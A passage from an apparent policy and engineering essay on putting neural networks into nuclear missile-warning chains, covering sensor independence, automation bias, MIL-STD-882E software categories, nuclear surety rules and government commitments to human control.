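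Agahi also suggests using AI to look for unusual sensor readings that indicate a fault. Such a network would be a monitor, and it could block a real warning, because no sensor has ever recorded an attack and the readings from one would also be unusual. It would therefore be safer for the network to prompt a call to the sensor site than to block the warning.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) was seeking AI that combines satellite images, radar data, live video and classified intelligence reports. The request, DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, covers space and missile threats in general. Peck (2026) presents the system as an aid to missile defence in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, while Agahi discusses it as a possible aid to nuclear warning.

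If officers saw only the combined result, the network's failure alone could cause either hazard, making it a failure set with one member. It could show an attack that no sensor had reported, as NORAD's computers did in 1979 and 1980, or discard one that every sensor had detected. Requiring satellites and radars to agree would no longer help, because the network would determine whether they agreed.

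A network can also make the sensors appear to confirm each other. Suppose it has learned that faint radar echoes are usually real when a satellite has just reported a launch. After a false satellite report, it accepts an echo that it would otherwise have rejected, and the display shows two sensors in agreement. Using one sensor to interpret another may give the best single estimate, but officers who treat the radar as separate confirmation are counting the satellite's report twice.

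DIU wants the software to show its reasoning, its confidence and the origin of its data within five seconds of the data arriving. These features could help officers trace a warning to its source. But the same software would produce both the warning and the explanation, so one error could affect both. Direct lines from the sensors, each with a simple display, would provide a separate check. DIU also wants the software to send outputs straight to other machines for automated command and control. If such an output started a military response, officers might not have time to make that check.

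An advisory neural network alongside the existing chain would give officers its assessment but couldn't raise or cancel a warning. It would help most if it used information that the sensors don't provide, such as launch notices or the recent movements of the other country's forces. In 1995, a program that matched radar tracks with launch notices might have identified the Norwegian research rocket. Conventional software could do this too, though, and somebody would still have had to enter the notice.

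If the network can only make officers check something again, its mistakes take up their time but don't change the warning. The network shouldn't count as a third vote unless its data are separate. If a warning requires two votes out of three, and the voters are a satellite channel, a radar channel and a network that reads the same satellite data, one patch of sunlit cloud could produce two votes for an attack and outvote the radar. That rule would be worse at preventing false alarms than requiring the satellite and radar to agree.

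### The officer as a channel

An officer can act as a separate channel only with information that doesn't come from the network and enough time to use it. An officer who sees only the network's conclusion and has two minutes to respond adds little. Petrov had both, at least to some extent, and he also considered American strategy, which the satellite system couldn't do. In ARP4754A's terms, this resembles functional independence.

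Officers' trust in the network can greatly affect how often they act on false alarms. If a network raises a false alarm with probability 10⁻³ a day, and officers with their own sensor data accept one false alarm in 100, the chance that they act on one is 10⁻⁵ a day. If they come to trust the network and accept half of its false alarms, the chance rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴ a day. Scepticism, however, can lead to more missed attacks. If the network misses 5% of attacks and officers reject 10% of the real warnings that reach them, the whole chain misses 14.5%.

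These acceptance rates are also invented, and aviation authorities don't consider it feasible to calculate such probabilities for pilots. But experiments show that people don't reliably check automated advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. These participants missed events the aid didn't report and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. The task was much simpler than assessing an attack, so the study doesn't show how often trained officers would make these mistakes.

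Recent evidence from war consists of individual incidents. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) uses one that CNN reported in September to argue that keeping a person in the loop doesn't remove the dangers of military AI. Agahi cites the 28 February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about AI-generated assessments that nobody has checked properly. AI's role in that strike is unsettled. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

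A network's false alarms might also be harder to recognise than the erratic American ones of June 1980. A network trained on simulated attacks is more likely to produce a false attack that looks plausible, and it could send the same picture to every command post.

Designers could help officers stay independent by showing them each sensor's report and asking for their judgement before revealing the network's. Commanders could estimate the acceptance rate by including wrong advice in exercises and counting how often officers follow it, although officers may behave differently when they think the missiles are real.

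### How the US military reduces software rigour

The US military has its own rules for reducing the rigour required of software when independent safeguards exist. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* sets minimum safety requirements for military systems whose contracts call for it. It describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, the same difficulty that the civil standards start from. Developers therefore choose the amount of work based on the severity of a possible accident and the degree of control the software has.

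The table gives the work that the 2012 text requires when the worst outcome is catastrophic.

| Control category | What the software does | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance for anyone to step in safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls hardware while independent safeguards have time to act, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | The same as category 1 |
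| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or provides information for critical decisions, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazard | The same, but without analysis of the code |
| 4, influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |

Software that shows an incoming attack and calls for an immediate response would probably belong in category 2. If the system has several redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition, detection and display, the software could move to category 3, and developers could leave out the code analysis. This reduction suits a warning chain better than ARP4754A's rules do, because it explicitly covers information that people use to make critical decisions. It is also less demanding than ARP4754A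 in one respect, because the definition of category 3 doesn't set a minimum level of rigour for the other mechanisms.

Leaving out the code analysis matters less for a neural network than for conventional logic, because a network's code determines little of its behaviour. The harder work of analysing the network's requirements and design remains.

A network that combines all the sensors would have difficulty qualifying for category 3, because detection and display would both depend on it. Developers of an advisory network might claim category 4 because officers don't have to follow its advice, but that claim would be hard to defend if officers relied on the network in practice. Category 4 also concerns "safety-related" information, which the standard defines as applying only to accidents in the two least severe classes.

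The standard wasn't designed with nuclear war in mind. Its most severe class starts at a single death or $10 million in losses, so it puts a fatal workshop accident and a nuclear war in the same class. It also defines a mishap as something that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. That definition fits a war that begins by mistake better than a deliberate attack that the chain fails to report.

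The current edition is Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and would recommend whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a civilian one. A revised edition would be MIL-STD-882F.

### What nuclear surety rules cover

Nuclear surety rules are meant to prevent accidents with nuclear weapons and any use without proper authority. The software rules for Air Force weapons are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), amended in 2022. They follow from four Defense Department standards, which require positive measures to:

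- keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion
- prevent deliberate arming or launching without orders from a competent authority
- prevent inadvertent arming or launching
- keep weapons secure

The manual applies to software that handles data to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. This list doesn't include missile-warning sensors or attack assessment, so a neural network used for warning would probably fall outside it. But the manual also covers other software that interfaces with anything on the list, so a network that sent data directly to targeting or launch software might need at least a test to show that it didn't disrupt that software.

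Even full compliance wouldn't protect against a mistaken decision. The manual traces each critical signal, such as a command to arm or launch, back to "human intent", the action of an authorised person. If a president believed a false warning and ordered a launch, the order would come from a competent authority, and crews could carry it out with every surety measure working correctly. The four standards don't cover missed attacks.

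A network that did come under the manual would have trouble passing. Reviewers examine software's source code, which should all be intelligible and easy to audit, even if a program generated it. The manual also counts external parameters and data files as software, which would seem to include a network's learned parameters, and nobody can audit those line by line.

For the most critical software, the manual also requires a verification organisation whose management, funding and technical work are separate from the developers'. This organisation does not share its safety findings with the developers and gets its own copy of their programming tools. The separate copy protects against tampering, but an error in the original tools would affect both organisations.

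The Department of Defense also certifies people, equipment and software before they take part in nuclear weapon operations, and reviews weapon systems against the four standards throughout their service. In June 2025 the Air Force was rewriting the software manual and expected to publish the new version later that year (Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025)), so the manual's scope may have changed.

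### Government positions and the arguments about them

Official commitments to human control mostly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. Keating recounts that in 2024 the United States and China agreed that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In its *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration made a broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use, and informing could include warning.

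President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It directs security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions (Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable. The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI follows the chain of command (Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026)).

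A rule that only humans may launch could still leave a network that combined all the sensor data to determine everything those humans saw. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if governments turn the principle into operational safeguards. In a warning chain, these could include direct sensor lines to each command post and a ban on starting a military response based on a network's output alone.

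Supporters of AI in warning argue that people can't process the growing amount of sensor data quickly enough in a crisis. Agahi accepts that AI could speed up the work, filter out false alarms and find faulty sensors, which would leave officers more of their few minutes for judgement. Agahi's main objection is that detecting a launch is different from deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military circumstances that AI may not take into account. Better detection wouldn't have settled whether the Norwegian launch of 1995 was a threat.

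In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) again argue that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Much of the disagreement depends on where the network sits in the chain. A filter that leaves every track visible is fairly well justified if its developers measure how many real launches it marks as false. Replacing separate sensor displays with one combined picture is much harder to justify, because it removes the comparison that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

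The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says that AI is entering nuclear systems before governments have adequate safeguards, and calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems with AI in mind. Reviewers could borrow common-cause analysis from civil aviation and look for any single component that could show a false attack, or hide a real one, at every command post.
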